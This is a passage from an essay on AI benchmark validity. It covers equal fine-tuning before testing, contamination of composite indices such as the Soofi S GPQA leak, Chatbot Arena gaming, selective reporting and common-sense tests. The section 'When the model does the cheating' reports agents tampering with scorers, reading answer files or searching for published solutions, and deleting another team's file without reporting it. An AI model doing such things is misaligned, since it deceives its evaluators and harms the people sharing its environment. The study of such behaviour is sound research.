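Leaked questions are unlikely to explain newer models' lead on MMLU, because they should have helped whether or not the answer options were listed. The lead largely disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The researchers also tested HellaSwag, which measures common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Newer models had no significant lead on either in the usual format, which lists no options, but led by 11 to 12 points once the options were listed.

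Giving models equal practice also changed how model families compared. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 for the same amount of compute, and Pythia did no better than guessing on either MMLU or GSM8K. Afterward, all three improved with compute along much the same curve. Practice can also make an ability seem to appear earlier. After 64,000 practice examples, models began to beat guessing on MMLU with about a twentieth of the compute they had needed before.

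The newer models may still have been better. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and the format of GSM8K, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones already knew. The change of format is evidence against that explanation for MMLU, but GSM8K had no equivalent check. The comparison also leaves out the cost of using a model. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of computing to train and scored about the same, but the newer model is far smaller and cheaper to run.

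Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models practice without using a separate collection of problems. Each model first trains on a single question with its answer. It then practises on the test questions without their answers, and the method rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. In published results, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had beaten the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had practised, the gap almost disappeared. Practising on the test questions could itself inflate scores, but in a check on one benchmark, models did almost as well on questions left out of the practice.

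One specialised version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It was trained on a stronger model's answers, which seems to have given it more than familiarity with the test.

### Whether equal practice makes rankings agree

If uneven practice distorts rankings, equal practice should bring the rankings on different benchmarks closer together. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* reports a test of this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If two benchmarks put $P$ pairs of models in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

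$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q} .$$

The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of 24% of model pairs before the practice and 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two mathematics tests went from modest ($\tau = 0.55$) to close (0.84).

The general factor also became stronger, with the first principal component explaining 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after the practice. Some of the apparent specialisation among these models therefore seems to come from what their developers had trained them on. But the component rises with the amount of computing used in pretraining, so it could still reflect developers' budgets.

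To check whether the fine-tuning itself had imposed the common order, the researchers measured how well the models predicted new text from 2025 before any of the practice. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice ($\tau = 0.78$), so most of the order was already there. For models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

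The selection of models and benchmarks may make the method look better than it is. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ greatly in size are easy to rank. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Equal practice also cannot cancel the effect of a leak, since only the exposed model has seen the answers. Some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so the method is hard to apply to them.

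A ranking after practice is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but it may mislead someone who will use the model as released. In Wang and Heckel's study, practice raised a model's score on a clinical diagnosis benchmark from a low level to about the accuracy of human doctors, but a hospital that used the same model without the practice should expect the low score.

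## Are broad measures easier to contaminate and game?

A measure can be broad because it is a single test meant to cover a wide ability, as MMLU is with its 57 subjects, or because it averages many tests of different kinds. Some broad measures are more exposed to leaks and manipulation than a test of one skill, but an average of many tests is often harder to distort than any single test in it.

### Why breadth might increase exposure

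The suspicion rests on four premises:

1. A broad test has to draw on public knowledge, which is also what developers train models on.
2. An open-ended ability has no complete set of tasks, so nobody can draw a fresh sample when the old items leak.
3. A broad claim covers untested tasks, so the test items must be new to the model, and outsiders can't check that they are.
4. A broad score makes a good headline, so developers put effort into raising it.

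Tests of knowledge tend to overlap with training data. A question about law or chemistry is fair only if someone could have learned the answer somewhere, and most of what people can learn is in the books and web pages that developers collect. A bank testing whether a model can sort complaints can avoid this overlap by using last week's letters, which never went online. But breadth doesn't explain the difference. ARC puzzles are meant to measure a very general ability without relying on acquired knowledge, whereas SWE-bench Verified covers one kind of programming work and takes all its items from public code, which is how its fixes leaked.

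Fresh test items are easy to get for some narrow skills. There are 810 billion ways to pick two six-digit numbers to multiply, and a program can draw a thousand new pairs, no harder on average than the published ones, and work out the answers. For reasoning, people have to write the new items, and nothing guarantees that these will be as difficult as the old ones. But few narrow tests are as easy to renew as multiplication. Open-source projects contain a limited number of past bug fixes, and hard science questions take experts a long time to write. It is therefore more useful to classify tests by whether a program can generate and mark the tasks than by how broad they are. Programs can't do this for most broad abilities, but they can't do it for many narrow ones either.

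The premise about novelty is much stronger. Angulo and colleagues define contamination relative to the capability claimed, so a broader claim turns more kinds of exposure into contamination. Practice on a hospital's discharge notes doesn't undermine the claim that a model can assign billing codes to that hospital's notes. But if the developer offers the same score as evidence of general medical reasoning, that practice could explain the score instead. Whether outsiders can check for exposure is a separate question that depends on whether the developer publishes the training data.

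However, narrow tests are easier to overfit. The answer key to GPQA-Diamond is 198 letters long. Vakde's ARC-only network cost less than a dollar, and a program that did well on dozens of different tests would presumably cost far more. To fake a high average, a developer has to find a separate trick for each test, or one trick that works on most of them.

### What averaging does to a leak

Part of the disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. If test $i$ has weight $w_i$ in an index and a leak raises its score by $\delta_i$ points, the index rises by

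$$\Delta = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i .$$

In an index of five equally weighted tests, a leak that adds 15 points to one test adds 3 points to the index. If all five leak and each gains 15 points, the index gains 15, the same as a single test would.

More tests also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of having leaked, independently of the others, and a leak always raises that test's score by 15 points. An index that averages five tests is completely clean only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time, compared with 80% for a single test. But the expected inflation is 3 points in both cases, because each leak raises the index by only a fifth as much as it raises the test's own score.

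Averaging also makes the inflation more predictable, provided that the errors on different tests are independent. If each test's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of an average of $n$ tests has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}} .$$

With five tests and $\sigma = 5$ points, the standard deviation of the error in the average is 2.2 points if the tests' errors are independent, 3.9 if their correlation is 0.5, and 5 if they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, even fifty tests would only reduce it to 3.6.

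The formula describes how errors vary around their average. Leaks nearly always raise scores, so their average effect is not zero. If leaks have raised the score on every test in an index by about 6 points, they have raised the index by about 6 points too, however many tests it contains.

How much a broad measure is distorted depends heavily on whether the distortions in its component tests have a common source, and some clearly do. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice at answering multiple-choice questions helped newer models on both a science test and a common-sense test. Combining multiple-choice tests into an index would remove little of that advantage.

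### Goodhart's law and Chatbot Arena

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) takes this observation, known as Goodhart's law, as a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement.

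Pressure to score well can make a test a worse measure of ability even if its items stay the same. Suppose models' scores differ for two unrelated reasons, their ability (with a variance of 4) and how much their developers prepared for this particular test (with a variance of 1). Ability then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. Suppose customers and investors then start to watch the test, so some developers prepare intensively while others don't, and the variance due to preparation rises to 4. Ability now accounts for only half the variance in scores.

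The example also applies to narrow tests. SWE-bench Verified is narrow, but it attracted plenty of effort because developers put it in their announcements. Breadth matters only indirectly, since a company that wants one figure for shareholders will prefer one that seems to describe the whole model.

Chatbot Arena became such a figure. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings $R$, under which model A should beat model B with probability

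$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}} .$$

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes. Visitors constantly submit new and varied questions, and there is no answer key to leak, so this very broad test is better protected against contamination than most narrow ones.

It was still open to gaming. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that the site let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, against 29.7% for 83 openly available models combined. Such data are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture rich in Arena data, its win rate on a related set of questions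 rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score did not improve. (Several of them worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.)

Picking the best of many results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead over another model corresponds to winning only 53% of the votes between them, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places.

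The site's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that private testing helped developers find the version people liked best. They objected that the simulation of this effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion* treated the versions as equally good. They compared this to treating the basketball player Stephen Curry's league-leading three-point shooting as the luckiest result among many identical players. They also noted that the training result came from a separate test in which a language model, not human voters, did the judging.

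The reply is partly right, because when versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine, and votes collected after release will gradually remove the part that was luck. But new votes don't correct for tuning a version to voters' tastes. In April 2025, an experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had optimised for conversation ranked second. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, and the operators changed their rules afterwards. A chatty style can win votes on both tax law and poetry, so a wide range of questions doesn't protect against it.

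### Choosing which results to show

Developers can also game a measure by choosing among tests, and breadth does make this easier. They can support a claim that one model is "more capable" than another with any selection from dozens of benchmarks, while a claim about SQL has to rest on an SQL test.

Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between them on any one benchmark is random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer runs twenty benchmarks and publishes the five on which its model compares best with the other. On average, those five will show a lead of about 3.6 points, even though every published number is accurate and no test item has leaked. Lambert's account of laboratories that tune on 50 or more benchmarks and publish a selection suggests that developers have plenty of benchmarks to choose from, although it doesn't establish how often they select results to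 hide bad ones.

The same freedom exists inside an average. In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, report that it had the best code averages in both languages among 17 open models. The English average combines two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. A third, LBPP, which its creators designed with contamination in mind, appears separately. The choice decides whether Soofi S beats Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture:

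| English programming benchmark | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 67.5 |
| LBPP | 31.0 | 38.1 |
| **Average without LBPP** | **72.0** | **69.9** |
| **Average with LBPP** | **58.3** | **59.3** |

Droste and colleagues report the LBPP results alongside the others and describe them as a weakness, so any reader can recalculate the average. Nothing suggests that they chose the components after seeing the scores. But a reader who saw only the code average would not know that the ranking depended on which components were included.

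### How GPQA questions got into a capability index

Soofi S is also a well-documented case of contamination in a composite measure. A chart in the first version of its report ranked models by a "Capability Index", the average of five parts: code, the mathematics test GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, an English average and a German average. Soofi S scored 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond, against 33.8% for Nemotron. Droste and colleagues attribute this mainly to a late training stage focused on reasoning.

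Then outsiders looked through the training data, which the consortium had disclosed, and found rephrased questions from the GPQA test itself, in English and in machine-translated German. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) identifies the source as a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to hold rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, to teach the model their formats.

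Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced the mistake to a file label. GPQA has no practice questions, and its only file is labeled "train" by default. The software that assembled QA-base selected data by that label, so it included the whole test. The same thing had happened with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

The leak could affect the index more than a one-fifth weight suggests. Before averaging the five parts, the consortium divided each one by the best model's score. If the best GPQA-Diamond score was 50.0%, the highest in the report's tables, each extra point there added $1/(0.5 \times 5)$, or 0.4 points, to the 100-point index. A point on GSM8K, where the best model scored about 86%, added only 0.23. This kind of scaling gives the most influence to the hardest tests, where a few remembered answers also make the most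 difference.

Soofi S's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the late stage of training. If the leak caused the whole rise, it added about 4.4 points to the index through GPQA alone. The leak's share of the rise is unknown and may be much smaller. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, and nobody has reported a leak in either. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the model's 9.6-point lead over Nemotron is barely larger than chance could produce.

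GPQA also entered the index twice more, through the English and German averages, and averaging dilutes a leak only if the leaked test appears once. It was also in the "held-out" group of tests, which the consortium had set aside while choosing its training methods so that it could check for over-tuning. The consortium had to withdraw that group.

In its reply, the consortium recalculated the results without GPQA for all the models and says the ranking did not change. It also points to a check by Ellamind, which tested the model on unpublished questions and confirmed the results. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, and two of the report's core team work there, so this isn't independent confirmation. The claim about rankings is easier to check, since the team has made about 152,000 individual results available.

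For future models, the consortium will check every dataset against a list of approved parts and search its training text for word sequences from test items. The list would have stopped this leak, but the search might well have missed it, because such searches miss rephrased and translated items. Droste and colleagues had also been watching scores during training, which did not help because the GPQA score climbed smoothly, like the others.

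A narrow, public set of questions leaked here, and the same could happen to any benchmark with a misleading file label. But breadth played some part, because the consortium was preparing its model for 25 benchmarks at once, using an automatic process, and included four test sets by mistake. Someone preparing for one benchmark would have been more likely to open the file and notice. Outsiders could find the leak only because they could see the data. If a company with closed data had made the same mistake, people would probably still accept the explanation about reasoning.

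### When the model does the cheating

In all these cases, people raised the score before or after the test, on purpose or by accident. An agent can also take a forbidden shortcut during the test, whether or not its developer wants it to.

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat during ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

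The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Among Google's models, it was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%, so a single scenario may explain a small gap but can't explain the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

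These rates show that models differ enormously in their tendency to cheat. A model with a strong tendency may bring it to every test that gives it tools, and averaging many such tests would not remove the effect. But the rates can't be used to calculate how much cheating inflates scores on other benchmarks, because deleting a colleague's file doesn't raise any score, and an agent that cheats might have managed the task honestly. Gray Swan also didn't set out to compare broad tests with narrow ones.

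The best evidence of how much cheating raises scores comes from a narrow benchmark. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 records audited. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they had searched the web for published solutions or read the file that held the answer. The 26.1% figure may slightly understate the models' ability, since a model that looked up a solution might have found one by itself.

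Forbidding web searches for the answer, and then threatening automatic failure, reduced models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when warned. Some cheating also moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a review by NIST, the US standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of records on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST had analysed old records that testers collected for other purposes, and warned that its software might have missed some cases. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also describes its own cheating rates as lower bounds, because the language model that reads its records can miss cases. Differences in the models and in their access to the web may also explain some of the gap. Even so, more than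 a third of the passes on a test of one specialised skill with a definite right answer came from cheating. A definite answer is easy to mark, but an agent that finds it written down gets full credit.

### When breadth makes the problem worse

Of the four premises, only the one about novelty holds for broad claims in general. Anyone who claims that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks must rule out that it saw similar tasks in training, and an outsider can't do that when the training data is closed. Choosing different test items can't fully remove this requirement, because it comes from the claim itself. The premises about public knowledge and fresh items depend on where a test gets its questions, and many narrow tests have the same problems. The premise about competitive effort applies to any score that people watch, broad or narrow.

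An index can be the safer measure if its parts differ in format and source, if each test counts once, and if someone other than the developer fixed the list before the scores came in. An index that a developer assembles for its own launch, from public multiple-choice tests it has practised for, meets none of these conditions. Adding ten more tests of the same kind would make that index look more reliable but would not make it more reliable.

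## What common sense is and who decides the right answer

To say that a model has common sense is to make one of the broadest claims about its capabilities, because common sense covers nearly everything a person might deal with on an ordinary day. AI researchers have wanted to give machines common sense since the 1950s, but they mean different things by it.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1959 that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of "immediate consequences of anything it is told and what it already knows" (quoted in *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*). For example, if you tell such a program that Anna left her only umbrella on the train, it should conclude that she will get wet if it rains on her walk home.

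Many researchers instead treat common sense as a body of knowledge. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe it as everyday background knowledge about objects, events, social relations, norms and likely consequences. Doug Lenat, who spent decades writing down such knowledge for a computer system called Cyc, told Communications of the ACM to think of it as "tens of millions of rules of thumb" that people almost never state. (Lenat thought a system needed logical reasoning as well.)

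A third definition, from social science, is based on agreement. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) defines common sense as the extent to which people share their community's beliefs and know that others share them.

### Three verdicts on a trip to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models, and 42 chose walking.

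Two of the replies get different results under different definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but then chose walking. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving, but its only argument was that producing the food to fuel a walk would pollute more than the drive.

Both models failed by McCarthy's definition, since neither concluded that the car had to be at the car wash. If common sense is a body of knowledge, Claude did better, because it evidently knew how a car gets washed. Sonar did better if common sense means sharing people's beliefs. When the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, 71.5% chose driving.

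Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found more replies like Claude's in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which tested 12 models on everyday tasks that could not work, padded with numbers that invited a calculation. Sometimes a model noticed the problem and helped with the task anyway. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact on its own in those cases, the models could often supply it. This is good evidence that a model can have knowledge and not act on it. It is weaker evidence about the cases where a model never mentioned the problem.

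### No agreed boundary

Nobody has settled what counts as common sense. Knowing that milk goes off in a warm room presumably counts, and knowing which bacteria are responsible presumably doesn't, but many cases fall in between. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) lists "What exactly is common sense?" among the field's open questions, along with how to test for it. As with language understanding, testers have no full list to sample from, so they can't show that their items are representative. Cyc can't serve as that list, because it contains only what its builders thought to write down and outsiders can't easily inspect it.

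Reading comprehension is vague too, because it is hard to say where understanding a text ends and knowing about its subject begins. Schools still test it and find the results useful, so I think the claim that a vague ability can't be measured is wrong.

The predictive validity of a reading test is easier to check than that of a common-sense test, because the designers of a reading test know what kinds of text pupils will have to read later. Gevers and Daelemans ask for the same kind of evidence for common-sense tests. Scores should predict results on other tasks that need common sense, and do so better than a measure of general ability would. So far they have found this for only a few tasks.

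### Knowledge that goes without saying

People rarely mention that a car has to be at the car wash, because everyone they talk to already knows. The wording of a written test can reveal the knowledge it is meant to test. In one scenario from *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the hidden difficulty is the weight of a couch, and one version of the prompt states that the couch is far too heavy to carry. A model that answers this version correctly has used a fact it was given, which is easier than thinking of the fact unprompted.

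Even a question that leaves the fact out directs attention to the right place. In ordinary life nobody asks you whether to bring the car, so you have to notice for yourself that it matters. A very easy question can also look like a trick. Christopher Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* describes an April 2026 run in which DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its written reasoning, then began to treat the question as a riddle and ended with "walk".

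Language also complicates testing for common sense. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Communications of the ACM that someone can have common sense without being able to speak, and wondered whether success on a test written in words shows skill with language, common sense, or something in between.

A question can describe a situation and leave the solver to supply the rest, as the car-wash question does. This works, but the more a question leaves out, the more readings it allows. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the testers for an unclear prompt. That complaint is weak for the car-wash question, because the stated goal makes the answer clear. It is stronger for a question about whether a guest's remark was rude, because the answer may depend on details that the tester took for granted and the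 solver imagined differently.

### How far people agree

Test designers usually decide what the commonsensical answer is, assuming that everyone else would agree. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested how much people agree about common sense. They collected 4,407 claims that might pass for common sense, some from people they had asked for examples and others from AI databases, news articles, political campaign emails and popular sayings. They then recruited 2,046 people online and gave each person 50 random claims, so each claim had about 23 raters. The raters reported whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

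If a share $p_i$ of raters agree with claim $i$, and a share $a_i$ correctly predict the majority's view, then the claim's consensus $c_i$ and its "commonsensicality" $m_i$ are

$$c_i = 2\left|p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|, \qquad m_i = \sqrt{a_i\,c_i}.$$

Consensus is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 predicted that most people would agree. That gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness ($a_i$) of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus is 0.14.

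Applied to the 71.5% who would drive to the car wash, the formula gives a consensus of 0.43. By this measure, people agree more about a debatable political opinion than about taking the car to the car wash. (Some of the 10,000 probably pressed a button without thinking, which is a drawback of settling answers by vote.)

Penn Today reports that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to how commonsensical a person was, but people who were better at understanding others' thoughts scored higher.

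Whiting and Watts also looked for sets of beliefs that many people share. According to seminar slides by Liu (2024), titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, only about 8% of people shared the same responses to a quarter of 50 selected claims, and almost nobody shared responses to half of them. Each person had rated so few claims that a statistical model had to fill in most of the answers, and Whiting and Watts think the model exaggerated the agreement.

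However, the measure is so demanding that the shared core can be small even when people widely agree on each claim. Suppose 90% of people give the usual response to any one claim, independently of their other responses. Only about 25% would then give the usual response to every claim in a set of 13, and about 7% would in a set of 25.

The choice of claims also affects the scores. About 64% of the claims were opinions rather than facts, and some came from campaign emails, which few AI researchers would use to test a model. Facts scored about 9 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, and claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about society. Testers can also drop contested items. Li and colleagues had five people judge each version of 141 scenarios and kept the 100 scenarios that met a set of conditions, including agreement by at least four of the five. This gives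 a clear answer key, but the test covers only the part of common sense that people agree on.

Some questions have a right answer however people vote. A car left at home doesn't get washed, even if 28.5% of people chose to leave it there. Disagreement therefore seems a serious problem for questions about manners, feelings and advice, where the right answer depends largely on other people's views, and a smaller one for questions about the physical world. Existing tests already have this problem to some degree. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

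### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 language models on the same 4,407 claims. A model's consensus score was how often it agreed with the human majority, its awareness score was how often it correctly predicted the majority's answer, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the two. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the human raters, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by current standards, did about as well as one version of GPT-4.

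A model can score low here without lacking common sense. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying about success and showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. It lost credit for disagreeing, even though 9 of the 21 human raters disagreed too. For an assistant, knowing what people think is surely more useful than sharing their opinions, so I would weight awareness more heavily than the combined score does.

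In a second experiment, the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. They calculated each claim's commonsensicality in that population, which correlated with the human result at 0.43 at most. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, so one group of people also predicts another imperfectly. Some of the disagreement between the halves must be noise, because each half had only about a dozen raters per claim.

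### After the answer goes viral

Public discussion can spoil any test item, especially one that depends on a fact people usually leave unstated. After the car-wash question spread, people explained the answer all over the web and stated that fact explicitly. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said that "you can't use those examples anymore" because models had learned them.

When Horrocks tried a version of the question on a range of models and settings in May 2026, about three months after it went viral, 21 of 51 runs still failed. Some of the models that failed may have finished training before the discussion began, or may have been trained on it without learning much. A failure still shows that a model can't reliably handle the question, but now that the question is well known, a pass may come from memory. Horrocks raises this doubt about Anthropic's models, which passed in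 their adaptive mode and which people had tested most on this question.

A defender of the old items could fairly say that a model which learned the fact from Reddit has still learned it, provided the model can apply it to other errands. Results from *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggest that it may not be able to. Nine models answered 84.9% of well-known riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of altered versions with the trick removed. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Similarly, a model that has memorised "drive" could give the wrong answer when somebody only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, an example from Li and colleagues.

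### One ability or several

Common sense may be several separate skills that share a name, such as knowing how liquids behave, sensing that a colleague is upset and noticing that a tool won't do the job. If so, perhaps testers should not have aimed for a single score. They could define each skill and measure it separately, so the lack of a clear boundary around common sense would matter less.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy varies with the kind of problem. Across 14 models, it averaged 61.5% when the hidden requirement was that something had to be present, like the car at the car wash, and between 82% and 93% for four other kinds of requirement. But 12 of the 14 models scored lowest on the same kind, so those questions may be harder rather than test a separate ability. Evidence for separate abilities would be stronger if different models were good at different kinds of problem.

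Gevers and Daelemans tested whether social and physical common sense are distinct in 23 models. If they are, a test of social common sense should best predict results on other social tasks. Overall, tests and tasks from the same domain correlated less than those from different domains. The comparison is limited because one task had only 31 items and the tests may not measure the skills they are named for. Still, the result suggests that splitting a test into sub-scores doesn't guarantee that each one measures a different skill.

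The results from Wu and colleagues fit the idea of separate skills better. Some of their tasks involved a tool that couldn't do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. GPT-5.5 spotted the problem and declined in 52.8% of these, against 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Other tasks involved breaking a rule, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes, and there Claude led by 63.1% to 46.4%. If one kind of task were harder than the other, that by itself wouldn't reverse the order of the two models. Claude also had the higher overall score, 54.8% against 45.5%, so anyone using that score to choose a model for work with tools would have picked the one that did worse on the tool tasks.

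## Common-sense tests and what their scores predict

Most tests of common sense use a simple task that seems impossible without common sense, such as working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. Their designers treat success at that task as evidence of the wider ability. Models have beaten several of these tests within a few years, so researchers have begun to check whether the scores predict anything else.

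### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. One of its items is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, or the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers seem to rely on knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container too small.

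The two sentences form a Winograd schema, named after a similar pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the items come in pairs. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both sentences and is right about only one, so it scores about 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. They would have rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

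Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, one of the designers, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. In most studies, people answered at least 92% of such questions correctly.

Machines did badly at first. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best entry in the only contest, held in 2016, got 58% in a preliminary round of 60 unpaired pronoun questions, and nobody won a prize. After large language models arrived, scores on the standard set rose from 63.7% in 2018 to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

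### Why the challenge failed as a test

Kocijan and colleagues think the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but wasn't an adequate test of common sense. They include two of its designers and the former graduate student whose system scored 72.5%. The designers had assumed that a machine would have to interpret pronouns the way people do, but language models could instead draw on patterns in an enormous amount of text. Leora Morgenstern, one of the designers, told Communications of the ACM that these patterns reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", but that common sense also connects ideas that are far apart in a text or that nobody has written down.

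The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow problem. Schemas were so hard to write that the designers couldn't choose a topic and cover it properly, and only one schema deals with what people know about each other's beliefs. The designers also decided not to ask for explanations, because they had no clear way to mark them. When other researchers later tested explanations, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the right reason.

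Flawed items can explain only a little of the 90%. Word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that models often did much better on these sentences than on the rest. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

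Practice probably explains more, because the system that scored 90.1% had trained on a large collection of similar sentences. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which such systems did significantly worse after researchers changed the training and tightened the scoring. However, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without any special training on pronoun problems. GPT-3 may have memorized some of the schemas, which had been on the web for years, but its result is hard to attribute to practice on the task alone.

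Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, argue that the challenge was never a comprehensive test of common sense. They think it looked like one because of early AI researchers' view of how understanding language relates to knowing about the world. Most people who work on language models reject that view. Without it, interpreting a pronoun seems to test only competence with language, and Browning and LeCun conclude that other language-based tests are also unlikely to reveal much about common sense.

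This explains why a high score meant so little, but it seems too sweeping as a verdict on written tests. The models that advised people to walk to the car wash understood every word of the question, but a written question was still enough to expose the gap that their fluent language had hidden.

### Removing what simple models can solve

Other researchers tried to save the method by removing items that had shortcuts. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid online workers to write 77,000 questions like Levesque's, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 survived. The researchers then applied a filter called AfLite:

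1. Train a language model on 6,000 of the questions, discard those, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
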